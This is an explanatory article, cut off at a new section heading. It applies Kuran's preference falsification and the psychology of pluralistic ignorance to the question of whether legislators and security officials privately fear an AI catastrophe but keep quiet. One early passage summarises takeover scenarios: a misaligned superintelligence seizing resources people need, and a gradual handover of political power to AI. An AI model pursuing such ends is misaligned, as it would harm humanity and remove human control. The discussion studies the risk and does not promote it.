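# Preference falsification and common knowledge in officials' silence about AI catastrophe

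## What is claimed about officials' silence on AI catastrophe

Some people who meet legislators and national security officials to talk about artificial intelligence (AI) report that many of these officials privately worry that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control from humanity. They report that in public, the officials say little about this worry or talk about smaller dangers. Economists, psychologists and political scientists have theories about why people might keep quiet about a worry that many of them share, and what might get them to speak.

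One such report comes from Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (June 2025), Soares recalls a dinner where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The strongest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied with worries "much bigger than that", about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a loop, and about superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map". The official thought this could start in as little as three years.

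This account is of one dinner and one unnamed official. Soares was arguing at the time that people in AI policy should speak more bluntly, had a book coming out, and writes that he can't share all the details of such evenings. At this dinner, the guests held back while the official spoke bluntly. Soares does not report what the official tells voters, though he adds that members of Congress who praised the book in private would not yet endorse it in public.

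### The three parts of the claim

Put together, reports of this kind amount to a claim with three parts:

1. Many officials fear an AI catastrophe.
2. They stay silent because they expect to pay for speaking, in votes, in standing or in their reputation for good judgement.
3. Each of them underestimates how many colleagues agree.

Each part of the claim can be true without the others. Most members of a committee might be worried about AI catastrophe but say nothing because the budget takes all their time, not because they are afraid. A legislator might know that half the caucus shares the worry and still keep quiet for fear of punishment by donors or party leaders. If only a handful of officials are worried, they might be afraid to say so and correctly believe that few colleagues agree. Colleagues can also misjudge one another's views without any fear, because the subject never comes up.

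Anyone who wants officials to speak could show them how many of their colleagues are worried about AI catastrophe, but this would make speaking safer only if the officials had underestimated that number and the danger came from their colleagues.

### What the words mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most mental work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, told Canadian members of parliament how superintelligence could go wrong. He said that developers grow modern AI systems through training instead of building them part by part, and do not understand how the resulting systems work. Developers can only approximately give a system the goals they want. A superintelligent system with slightly wrong goals might take the resources people need to survive and use them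 for its own purposes. Krueger also described a slower scenario in which people hand over their jobs, and then political power, to AI systems that make decisions too quickly for humans to participate meaningfully.

From here on, "AI catastrophe" means human extinction or permanent loss of human control caused by advanced AI. The Iranian example from the dinner does not meet this definition. A new nuclear state would be a grave danger, but a human government would still control the weapons.

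Politicians do not keep to this usage, which makes their silence harder to measure. In September 2026 Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were promoting a bill on catastrophic risks, which Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* describes as nuclear or biological threats that AI makes possible. A senator can therefore talk often about catastrophe without mentioning loss of control. Politicians who talk about AGI may not be worried about loss of control either. *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026), a survey of politicians' public statements that its author compiled largely with language models, lists Representatives Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie among those who take AGI seriously, but finds that both worry only about losing an AI race to China.

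Three more terms separate what officials think from what they say. A private belief is what a person thinks and would say if nobody could hold it against them. A public position is what a person says, signs or votes for where others can see it. A second-order belief is a belief about what other people believe. Suppose an office brings in new scheduling software. An employee thinks it is worse than the old system (her private belief), says at a staff meeting that it is working well (her public position), and believes that most of her colleagues like it (her second-order belief). The same may be true of all her colleagues, and nothing said at the meeting would reveal it.

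Officials' public positions are easy to find. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, for example, records Representative Jill Tokuda telling a witness at a 2025 House hearing that artificial superintelligence was "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". Private beliefs are much harder to establish, and even a private conversation does not settle what an official believes. Soares reports that people sometimes tell him elected officials are probably just saying what they think their supporters want to hear. If that is right, the official at the dinner was taking a position in front of a small audience that cared about AI danger, and might have sounded quite different at a dinner of chip manufacturers. Soares also gives no hint of the official's second-order beliefs, meaning what the official thought other officials believed.

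### The 2023 Statement on AI Risk

The idea that people were hiding their concern about AI predates the dinner and was first applied to AI researchers. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement by the day of its release. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton and Bengio and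 led AI research at Meta at the time, did not sign. None of Meta's leaders did, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Few signatories had held political office. Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, was one who had, and the list on the Center's *Statement on AI Risk* page includes Ted Lieu, a serving member of the US Congress from California.

In a short preamble above the sentence, the organisers wrote that people were discussing a broad range of AI risks, but that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe ones. They wanted the statement to overcome this obstacle, open up discussion, and "create common knowledge" of the growing number of experts and public figures who take those risks seriously. In the technical sense, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. DW's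 *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted the preamble on the day of release, so the organisers had stated their purpose before anyone could know how the statement would fare.

The people behind the statement believed something close to the three-part claim about their own field: that researchers hid their worry, feared the consequences of voicing it, and misjudged what their colleagues thought. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that many people would express concern privately, and that even within the AI community there was a "very common misconception" that there were only a handful of "doomers". He called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. Krueger, who initiated it, told the Canadian members of parliament that extinction was a taboo topic for most of his time in the field and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised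 it.

Both men, however, were talking about researchers and executives. Legislators answer to voters, donors and party leaders, so the penalties that kept a young researcher quiet may not be the ones that matter in Congress. The statement also told officials little about one another's views, because Lieu and only a few other officials had signed it alongside people like Hinton and Altman.

The sentence also gave no argument, and DW remarked that it left out what the risks were, how severe they might be and what anyone should do about them. Hendrycks told Roose that it was deliberately short, because a long list of proposed interventions would have diluted the message, and the Center wanted signatures from experts who disagreed about specific risks and remedies. If the sentence moved anyone, it did so because of who had signed it. A reader may conclude from the names that the danger is more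 serious than he had thought or, if he was already worried, that it is now safe to say so.

Campaigners have since adopted this vocabulary in their work with parliaments. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* recounts García Martínez's briefings of more than 70 UK parliamentarians for the campaign group ControlAI between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. It describes the group's aim as building "common knowledge of AI risks". This looks like a looser use of the term, because a private briefing can teach a member of parliament a lot about AI but does not by itself show them what other members think.

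### Other reasons for saying nothing

An official might stay silent about AI catastrophe because they fear the consequences of speaking. The other main explanations are ignorance of the subject, disbelief, other priorities and the limits of the official's role.

Some people who want officials to speak about AI catastrophe attribute their silence to ignorance rather than fear. The head of CeSIA, a think tank that briefs policymakers on AI risk, estimates in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic risk. By the same writer's rough count, at least a third of the policymakers encountered at international forums did not know that serious people see a big problem. The writer tells readers to discount these guesses because CeSIA exists to hold such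 conversations. The Washington policy adviser Sam Silverman described something similar when warnings from researchers at Anthropic went viral in September 2026, telling reporters that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, part of the online supplement to Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also identifies getting people to understand the threat as the major impediment to their recognising it.

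Other officials have heard the warnings and think they are wrong. President Trump, asked that same month whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, answered, "No, I don't have any", as Sanger and Volz report in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*. Pentagon officials also dismissed the extinction warnings, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026). These public denials could in principle hide private worry. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) provides stronger evidence, quoting a senior House Democrat who said of the researcher who had set off the alarm, "I think he's wrong." This lawmaker spoke anonymously and so had little to lose by admitting concern.

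A worried official may also give priority to other issues. Voters give officials little encouragement to focus on AI. The head of CeSIA notes that it barely appears as a category in most polls about which issues matter, far behind prices, immigration and health care. Officials also have little time. When the September warnings came, the House had four days of session left before the elections, and its leaders had scheduled a narrow bill on data centers.

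Officials are sometimes silent because of the job itself. Serving officers and civil servants do not usually announce their own views on policy, whatever the subject. Legislators are freer to speak, but they divide the work among committees. The anonymous Democrat supported a select committee on AI partly because it "would be a waste" to have staff learn the subject in depth when a specialised panel could do it for them. Solender reports that some members privately disliked the proposal because the new panel might clash with existing committees over jurisdiction. A member can leave AI to the people assigned to it without being frightened or indifferent.

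There is decent evidence that speaking about AI catastrophe can hurt an official's reputation. *Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023) describes a White House press secretary who could not suppress her laughter when asked whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill everyone on Earth. The anonymous Democrat told Solender that people who arrive with extreme predictions usually undermine their credibility. After the September warnings, Senator Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks shared posts in which people asked whether the researcher was coordinating with nonprofits that give to liberal causes, so a Republican who repeated his message could expect questions about loyalty. This evidence does not show that any particular official kept quiet to avoid such reactions, and the Democrat who spoke to Solender does not believe the extreme predictions.

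The claim is that officials privately worry about AI catastrophe and that social pressure keeps them quiet. Only one of the five explanations for their silence, fear of the consequences of speaking, is consistent with both parts. If officials are mostly ignorant or unconvinced, they have little worry to hide. If they are worried but busy, or think AI is someone else's responsibility, social pressure isn't what keeps them quiet.

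The explanations can also reinforce one another, as when advocates' caution keeps officials uninformed. The head of CeSIA describes a joint submission to an international consultation by around ten civil society organisations, most of which had endorsed a call for red lines on AI. The final text named no specific risk, because its drafters feared that high officials who disagreed with a named risk would dismiss the whole submission. Soares's dinner fits the same pattern, since nobody at the table would have brought up superintelligence if the official had not already known about it.

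By late 2026 dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, were speaking openly about AI catastrophe. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that in December Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI threatened "the very future existence of the human race". So officials' silence is only partial, and some of it has already ended.

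## Preference falsification: professing less concern than one has

Preference falsification is presenting a public position that differs from one's private view because of perceived social pressure. The economist Timur Kuran introduced the term in a 1987 article and developed the idea most fully in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. If some officials who fear an AI catastrophe keep quiet because they expect to suffer for speaking out, his theory describes the choice they face and what would have to change before they spoke.

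Kuran's best-known examples come from dictatorships. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), he asked why the Iranian revolution of 1978–79 surprised nearly everyone. Sixteen months before the monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted that it would succeed. Kuran argued that people who disliked the government hid their feelings while the opposition looked weak, so nobody could see how many people opposed it. He later explained the fall of communism in Eastern Europe the same way in *Now out of Never* (1991).

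Kuran thought that terror was only one reason people falsify their views, so his account could apply to members of Congress, who do not face a secret police. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's review of Kuran's *Private Truths, Public Lies* in The New Republic recounts the book's example of the Soviet Writers' Union, which voted unanimously to denounce Boris Pasternak as an enemy of the state for writing *Doctor Zhivago*, although its members widely admired him and the novel. Kuran argued that the state often lacked the resources to compel this sort of conduct by force, and that people conformed in large part because of their guesses about what others thought, or thought normal.

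### What a speaker weighs

In Kuran's account, a person deciding what to say in public weighs the effect on the outcome, the effect on her reputation, and the value of candour, meaning the satisfaction of saying what she really thinks. An early paper of his, which *Quick Take* quotes, includes candour because people sometimes oppose a popular policy even though they know that they cannot change it and that powerful groups will think less of them. They must get some benefit from speaking honestly, which they lose when they don't.

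The economist Eric Rasmusen's *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies* (1996) illustrates preference falsification with a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose a man wants a policy set at 30, but saying 70 would most please the people around him. If he cares little about his reputation, he may say 30. If he thinks he can't affect the outcome and doesn't much mind being untruthful, he may say 70. Most likely he will say something in between.

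Kuran's 1989 article turns the choice into a formula. Let *x* be the position a person would take in a secret ballot and *y* the position she takes in public, both between 0 and 1. The value to her of saying *y* is

V(y) = R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|)

R stands for reputation. It grows with the share of people who publicly take the same side, because allies give one another company, support and a sense of importance. N stands for candour, which is greatest when *y* equals *x* and shrinks as the two move apart. The formula leaves out the outcome because Kuran assumes that, in a whole society, one person's voice has almost no effect on it.

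The candour term implies that people with the strongest private views should resist pressure longest, since they would have to misrepresent themselves the most. Kuran points out that many of the Shah's supporters switched to Khomeini as the Shah's fall became more likely, while others stayed loyal at great risk even after he was gone. Among officials who fear an AI catastrophe, the most alarmed should therefore speak first, other things being equal. A colleague who heard only from them might conclude that only extremists worry about AI.

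Ignoring a person's influence on the outcome makes more sense for an Iranian shopkeeper than for the chair of a Senate committee. Rasmusen objects that people in small groups know their speeches and votes may be decisive. They might then exaggerate or conceal how extreme their views are to get their way, a motive that has little to do with reputation or candour.

### An invented example

Suppose an official privately fears an AI catastrophe. If she says so in public, she gains 6 from being candid and loses 10(1 − *s*) in reputation, where *s* is the share of her peers who have already spoken. She loses 10 if nobody has spoken and 5 if half of them have. Her speaking would not by itself change policy. If she stays silent, she gains and loses nothing.

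She speaks once 6 is at least 10(1 − *s*), which happens when *s* reaches 0.4. This share is her threshold, so if she has 50 peers, she waits for 20 of them to speak. Her private belief is the same when 19 have spoken as when 20 have, so a sudden change in what she says doesn't necessarily mean she has changed her mind.

Small changes to the example can move her threshold a long way:

| Change to the example | She speaks when | Share of peers needed |
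|---|---|---|
| None | 6 ≥ 10(1 − *s*) | 0.4 |
| Candour is worth only 3 to her | 3 ≥ 10(1 − *s*) | 0.7 |
| Donors add a fixed cost of 3 | 6 ≥ 10(1 − *s*) + 3 | 0.7 |
| Donors add a fixed cost of 7 | 6 ≥ 10(1 − *s*) + 7 | No share is enough |
| She expects her voice to improve policy, which is worth 4 to her | 6 + 4 ≥ 10(1 − *s*) | 0 |
| She expects an early warning to backfire, which costs her 2 | 6 − 2 ≥ 10(1 − *s*) | 0.6 |

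If donors add a fixed penalty of 7 for speaking, the official would stay silent even if all her colleagues had spoken, because they can't protect her from her donors. Anyone who wants her to speak would have to win over the donors or make candour matter more to her.

The outcome is also hard to leave out when the subject is human extinction. An official who thinks everyone may die, and that her speech has even a tiny chance of preventing it, has a reason to speak that might outweigh any damage to her career. If she stays silent anyway, she may think her voice makes no difference, she may think speaking now would set the cause back, or she may be less worried than she sounds in private. Kuran's formula covers only the first case.

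### Beliefs about risk

The word "preference" fits a choice between policies better than it fits a belief about danger, such as an official's belief that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Kuran has a companion term, "knowledge falsification", for deliberately misrepresenting what one knows or believes under perceived social pressure.

People who misrepresent what they want usually also misrepresent what they believe, because they have to give reasons for the preference they profess. A legislator might privately favour a halt to the development of superintelligence but publicly oppose one. When a reporter asks her why, she says that serious scientists regard loss of human control as science fiction, which she knows is untrue. She has then misrepresented her beliefs as well as her preference. Another legislator might misrepresent only her preference, saying openly that AI could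 cause human extinction but pretending to oppose a halt just to stay in line with her party.

Knowledge falsification harms more than the person who engages in it, because other people use what she says as evidence. Kuran argues that the harm is greatest on subjects where people learn mostly from one another rather than from experience. Extinction is an extreme case, since nobody has lived through one. A junior member of Congress who hears respected colleagues dismiss the danger may reasonably take this as a sign that there is little to worry about.

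Kuran claims that when people hide their views, they impoverish public debate, and over time people lose the arguments for those views. As The New Republic's review puts his point, ideas that are "unthinkable" because people look down on anyone who entertains them may eventually become "unthought". Because people at first keep the idea to themselves, their successors never hear it and so have no such view to hide.

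If something like this has happened with AI, earlier concealment could have caused some of the ignorance that advocates find among policymakers, and anonymous surveys would find little hidden worry. But the arguments about AI catastrophe have remained public, and Soares and Yudkowsky filled a book with them. At most, officials might have stopped hearing them within their own circles. Kuran and Sunstein (1999) allow for this in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, writing that social pressure can change what one subgroup says in public without affecting everyone else. Whether this has happened on any particular committee is an open question.

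Kuran and Sunstein were mainly worried about the opposite error. Their article is largely about mass scares over minor risks, and one of its main cases is the alarm over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. They argue that once a view of an event seems to have become the norm, people who want to protect their reputations will endorse it whatever they think. The same pressure can therefore make people profess more concern than they have, as some members of Congress who now speak openly about AI catastrophe may be doing.

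### What does not count as falsification

An official falsifies her preferences when social pressure leads her to take a different position from the one she would take if nobody could hold it against her. Many people who say less than they believe are not doing this.

Preference falsification differs from lying. A finance minister who denies that the currency is about to be devalued is lying, but to prevent a run on the banks rather than to fit in. An official can also falsify her position using only true statements. She might answer every question about extinction by listing diseases AI could help cure, until her listeners conclude that she isn't worried.

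**Silence.** Kuran distinguishes self-censorship, which is withholding a view, from falsification, which is professing a view one does not hold. Much of what people call officials' silence about AI is self-censorship in this sense. Fear can cause either, and the invented example above also applies to silence. Kuran's 1989 formula fits silence less well, because he assumes that everyone does better by backing one side or the other than by staying silent. That is reasonable for a country where the government demands displays of loyalty, but most American officials can avoid the subject of AI catastrophe for years without anyone asking for their views.

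**Tact.** An official who leaves human extinction out of a talk to eight-year-olds is sparing the children, not protecting herself.

**Loyalty to an agreed line.** British ministers defend the cabinet's decisions in public even if they argued against them in private. Because this rule is well known, a minister's speech reveals little about her private beliefs. A minister who disagreed with the government's line would be falsifying her preference if she told people it was her personal view in order to stay in favour.

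**Choosing a milder true argument.** A legislator who fears extinction might argue for safety testing by saying it would also prevent fraud. If she believes this and thinks it is her best chance of winning votes, she is trying to affect the outcome. But fraud may be the better argument only because her colleagues would laugh at a warning about extinction. In that case, social pressure affects what she says even if she doesn't care about her own reputation.

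### Hard cases

An official who fears extinction more than AI-aided weapons might warn only about the weapons. Leahy and Gabe, who campaign for a halt to AGI development, would judge her harshly. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, they argue that hiding one's beliefs in a way that predictably leads others to believe false things is lying, whatever the motive. They were writing about AI safety advocates and company leaders, but the standard would apply equally to officials.

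One commenter on the post disagreed. He had spoken to people in and around AI policy while helping to evaluate a grant, and guessed that many of them promoted regulation by talking about AI-designed bioweapons while worrying more about AI taking over. He did not call this lying, because they did believe in the danger from bioweapons and nobody had asked them about takeover. Another commenter pointed out that if he doesn't mention his iron supplement, people will wrongly assume he doesn't take one, but nobody would call him dishonest.

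The iron supplement is a poor comparison for a legislator, since her listeners care a great deal about what she thinks the worst danger is. Still, she doesn't seem to be falsifying her position every time she talks about weapons. If a reporter asks whether weapons are her greatest worry and she says yes to avoid looking foolish, she is falsifying it. If nobody asks, it depends on why she left extinction out and what her listeners take her to mean. An outsider usually can't tell. Senators Cruz and Klobuchar's bill on nuclear and biological threats would look the same whether or not its sponsors privately feared something worse.

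An official who says nothing about AI because it is outside her brief is not falsifying her preferences, since she has a private belief but takes no public position. But this excuse is easy to abuse. A transport official who gives interviews about trade and immigration, but cites the limits of her job only when superintelligence comes up, is probably avoiding the subject for another reason.

The most awkward case is an official who thinks there is only a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. She can truthfully say it probably won't happen, but she misrepresents her belief if she says there is no risk or joins in laughing at people who worry. On Kuran's scale, the distance between a private 0.05 and a public 0 is tiny, so she loses almost no candour by concealing her belief. But a 5% chance that everyone dies could justify a great deal of regulation. If *x* measured how much regulation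 she wants, it might be 0.8, and a public position of 0 would then be a serious misrepresentation. Officials who think the probability of catastrophe is modest may find it easy to keep quiet about that belief, yet hold policy views they would find it painful to deny.

Real answers can be even harder to classify. At a Senate hearing, Senator Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, a former US intelligence research official then running the RAND Corporation, what risk AGI posed and how likely it was to matter soon. According to a lightly paraphrased transcript by another commenter on the post, Matheny replied that he didn't know and that the question was really difficult. He then recommended independent tests and audits, and controls on where large amounts of computing power go. The commenter thought this did not reflect Matheny's real beliefs. Someone else replied that calling "I don't know" a lie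 was a stretch. An honest person with no firm estimate could have given the same answer.

### What speaking might cost a security official

In the invented example, the 10 stands for everything an official loses by being the first of her peers to speak. If she works in national security, she could face ridicule and lose her credibility, security clearance or chance of promotion. The evidence for these consequences is uneven.

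Ridicule is the best documented, since the White House press secretary laughed publicly in 2023. The commenter who guessed that policy people hide their worries also says that congressional staffers are polite to inexperienced advocates in meetings and laugh about it over drinks afterwards. He admits that he is not closely involved himself.

The economics paper *Acceptable Discourse* helps to explain why an opinion about the future would affect how people treat the person who holds it. It proposes that listeners treat opinions as signals of a person's values, and that people care about the esteem these signals bring. Listeners may treat a security official's opinions as signals of something closer to competence. An intelligence analyst's job is to say which threats are real, so if her superiors think she has fallen for a science-fiction story about AI, they may trust her less on other threats,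 such as Iran.

People to whom this has happened are harder to find. The same commenter had heard second-hand of one person in Washington who lost standing after admitting to serious concern about AI takeover. The senior House Democrat who spoke anonymously to Solender about lost credibility was describing other people. Leahy and Gabe accept that honesty brings "a personal hit in the short term", but write that people can now discuss extinction risk without seeming weird. None of these reports comes from a security official.

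The claim about clearances is weaker still. The US government's guidelines for granting them cover matters like foreign ties, debts and the mishandling of secrets, and do not mention opinions about AI. A clearance can still keep an official quiet, because she may not repeat what she learned in a classified briefing. But she would then be obeying a secrecy rule, and would do so even if all her colleagues agreed with her.

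Promotion is a more plausible worry, since superiors have considerable discretion over it. Once the president and Pentagon officials had dismissed the extinction warnings, anyone in the department who publicly disagreed would have been contradicting her own leadership. But no official appears to have said on the record that she lost a promotion for disagreeing in this way, so the harm to security officials' careers is, for now, a reasonable guess.

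If the guess is right, much of the penalty for voicing concern comes from superiors, not peers, and would behave like the fixed cost from donors in the table. An officer might know that half of her fellow officers share her fears and still expect the general who decides on her promotion to think she has lost her judgement.

### Can the theory be wrong?

The main objection to Kuran's theory is that it can explain any silence after the fact. A believer in the theory can say that an official who says nothing was under too much pressure, that one who speaks did so because enough of her peers had spoken first, and that one who tells an interviewer in confidence that she isn't worried was perhaps afraid of a leak. Kuran complained that after a revolution almost any writer with some imagination can make it look inevitable, and his own theory can be misused in the same way.

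The objection has force because nobody can directly observe the quantities in the formula. Rasmusen notes that the book mostly does not explain where the values of reputation and candour come from. Anyone who chooses the 6 and the 10 after seeing what the official did can always make the formula fit. In the table, an official who cares little about candour and an official who fears her donors both speak when 70% of their peers have spoken, so watching them would not reveal which was which.

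Observers also cannot infer what people want from what they do. Kuran (1990), in *Private and Public Preferences*, gives the example of someone who joins a riot against the government. The rioter has shown that he would rather riot than not, but he may have no wish to change the government and simply think it dangerous to stay out of the riot. By the same reasoning, a member of Congress who signs a letter about extinction from AI may only be avoiding an argument with colleagues who signed it.

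Researchers can avoid some of these problems in a laboratory, where they control the rewards. Duffy and Lafky (2018), in *Living a Lie*, tested a model of people whose opinions gradually shift until a formerly unpopular view has majority support. The timing and speed of the group's public switch to the new view depended on the rewards for conformity relative to those for truthful expression. This supports Kuran's account of the choice, but it cannot show how large those rewards are for a member of Congress.

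The best reply to the objection is that the theory predicts a gap between anonymous and attributed answers. If social pressure is holding officials back, more of them should say they fear an AI catastrophe when they are sure their answers can't be traced than when their names are attached. The gap should be wider among people with more to lose, such as serving officers rather than retired ones. If officials are quiet because they are unconvinced or have other priorities, their answers should be much the same either way. A careful survey that found no gap would be strong evidence against the theory, unless earlier silence had already erased the private belief.

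A gap between public and private answers would be weaker evidence in favour of preference falsification. A minister who follows the agreed line when speaking under her own name would also answer differently in private, and so would someone who enjoys saying alarming things when nobody can hold her to them. The New Republic review raises a related doubt about whether private views are always the "true" ones. People sometimes say in public what they think right on reflection, and what they say in private depends on the company too.

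Confidentiality does not remove the wish to please, either. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* reports that in confidential interviews with 1,452 students at Northwestern and the University of Michigan, 88% said they had pretended to be more progressive than they were. One reader asked whether that answer could itself be preference falsification. Another could not find the original study and suspected that the students were telling researchers with a clear point of view what they wanted to hear. The official at Soares's dinner may also have been saying what listeners wanted to hear.

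## Pluralistic ignorance: misjudging what colleagues think

The third part of the claim is that each official underestimates how many colleagues fear an AI catastrophe. If so, officials are in a state of pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group misjudge what most of the others privately think. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023) describes such groups as confidently mistaken about where they stand.

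Pluralistic ignorance is an error shared by a group, so one senator who misjudges an otherwise well-informed Senate is mistaken but isn't an example of it. A group can overestimate or underestimate how common a view is. Miller cites a study of Vassar College, where students thought their peers were more liberal than they actually were, apparently because the most liberal people on campus were also the most vocal. Officials could likewise overestimate how many of their colleagues fear an AI catastrophe, especially now that dozens of members of Congress talk about it openly.

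### From fraternities to lecture halls

The psychologist Floyd Allport wrote in 1924 about an "illusion of universality of opinions". He and his student Daniel Katz introduced the term "pluralistic ignorance" in 1931. In a survey of college students, Katz had found that most white fraternity members said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities. But they thought most other members objected, and most consistently voted against admission.

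For decades afterwards, pluralistic ignorance was studied mainly by sociologists and pollsters interested in large groups. Members of a large group hear from only a few of the others, and those few may be unusual. In prisons, for example, the guards with the most hardline views tended to appoint themselves spokesmen, so their colleagues concluded that guards in general were harsher than they were.

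Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland showed in 1987 that people can make the same mistake about a group they are looking at. Their best-known example is a confusing lecture where nobody raises a hand when the lecturer asks for questions. Each student keeps quiet to avoid looking stupid, but assumes the others are quiet because they understand. In their experiment, participants who were afraid to ask for help with a confusing assignment thought the others hadn't asked because they weren't confused.

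People who hide their own feelings still take everyone else's behavior at face value. Miller gives two explanations. One is that people overestimate how much their feelings show, so a frightened person thinks she looks more frightened than the calm-looking people around her. The other is that people feel their own embarrassment directly but can only guess at anyone else's, so they come to believe it affects them more than it affects others.

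Suppose a witness tells a committee that AI could escape human control, and no member asks about it. One member is alarmed but stays quiet because she doesn't want to seem gullible. She assumes her colleagues are quiet because they see nothing to worry about. Several of them may also be alarmed and making the same assumption about her.

The mechanism is weaker when nobody has raised the subject. Lütz and Wardil's *The Evolution of Pluralistic Ignorance* (2024) models groups in which everyone starts by doing nothing and treats this inaction as the norm. This fits a lecture hall after the lecturer has invited questions. But a legislator who never mentions AI usually hasn't turned down an invitation to discuss it, so her colleagues may draw no conclusion from her silence. They may still underestimate her concern, but from a lack of information rather than a misreading of her silence.

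### Hiding a view and misjudging others

Preference falsification is about what a person says, while pluralistic ignorance is about what people think others believe. Either can occur without the other. Imagine a committee of 20 members, 12 of whom privately fear an AI catastrophe. Four of those 12 might be in these positions:

| | Right about colleagues | Wrong about colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Public position true to belief** | Ana warns about human extinction in her speeches. She knows that 11 colleagues share her fear. | Ben gives the same warnings. He thinks only two colleagues agree with him. |
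| **Public position false to belief** | Carla tells reporters the danger is science fiction. She knows that 11 colleagues share her fear, but expects her biggest donor to drop her if she admits to it. | David also says it is science fiction. He thinks only two colleagues agree with him and that the rest would laugh. |

Suppose someone polls the committee anonymously and shows every member the result. Ana and Carla learn nothing new, and Carla goes on calling the danger science fiction because the poll has no effect on her donor. Ben learns that he has more allies than he thought, which might affect his tactics, but he was already speaking. The poll might persuade only David to stop misrepresenting his view.

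Even David might stay silent after seeing the poll. He learns that 11 of his 19 colleagues agree with him, but also that eight don't, and one of those eight may chair the committee. Miller makes a similar point about white American parents in the 1950s. A parent who learned that most white neighbours accepted children of different races playing together might still have kept her child at home if she expected even a few neighbours to object. David may also be waiting for colleagues to speak, not just to agree with him. The poll adds no speakers, so it can help him only by making him expect less ridicule.

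Soares reports that members of Congress praised his book in private but would not endorse it in public. They could be like Carla or David. To find out which, someone would have to ask them what they think their colleagues believe.

### Student drinking

The most famous research on pluralistic ignorance is Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller's 1993 work on drinking at Princeton University. Students rated how comfortable they were with drinking on campus and how comfortable they thought the average student was. On average, they rated other students as more comfortable than themselves. The samples were modest. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), which reconstructs classic experiments, lists 132, 242 and 94 students for three of the studies.

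Prentice and Miller also followed some students through a semester. *Coevolutionary Dynamics of Actions and Opinions in Social Networks* (2022) recounts that by December the men's own attitudes had moved towards the heavy-drinking norm they thought their peers supported. This shift brought actual opinion closer to what they had mistakenly believed it to be. Similarly, a new member of Congress who is worried about AI but thinks no one else is could gradually stop worrying.

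If students drink partly because they misjudge one another, telling them so should reduce their drinking. Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, tested this on 452 first-year students at Princeton. Some discussed how students misjudge their peers' comfort with drinking, and the others discussed how to make responsible decisions about alcohol. Four to six months later, the researchers questioned 143 of them again. Those who had discussed the misperception reported 3.10 drinks a week, and the others 5.05.

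The effect looks large, but it was only just statistically significant (p = 0.05). The researchers also assigned whole residential groups to one discussion or the other, but their main analysis treated each student as independent, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-value suggests.

Schroeder and Prentice suggest that the discussion worked by weakening the pressure to conform. Miller notes that it most affected students who were highly vulnerable to social influence. It does not seem to have worked by correcting the students' estimates. On an 11-point scale, the gap between the students' own comfort and the comfort they attributed to the average student fell from 0.78 to 0.25, with no sign that it fell further among those who had learned about the misperception. Perhaps the effect came from hearing other students admit their doubts aloud, which is different from privately reading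 a statistic about them.

Larger trials on student drinking do not support the claim in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) that interventions which simply reveal what people privately believe "produce rapid behavioral change". Cochrane's *Social norms interventions are not effective enough on their own* (2015) reviewed 70 trials with 44,958 students. After four months or more, the programmes had reduced drinking by about 0.9 drinks a week from a baseline of 13.7, which the reviewers considered too little to matter in practice. *Process and outcome evaluation of a social norms approach intervention* found that a later campaign at the University of Antwerp made students' estimates of their peers' drinking more accurate but did not significantly change how much they drank.

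There are two reasons not to treat these results as a refutation. First, *A Critical Appraisal of the Social Norms Approach as an Interventional Strategy* argues that the Cochrane reviews combined very different programmes, some of which mixed information about peers with unrelated health advice. Second, the review describes the error as misjudging how much other students drink, whereas Prentice and Miller studied misjudgments of how other students feel about drinking. For an official, this is the difference between learning how many colleagues have spoken about AI catastrophe and learning how many would approve if she spoke about it.

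### Saudi men and women's work

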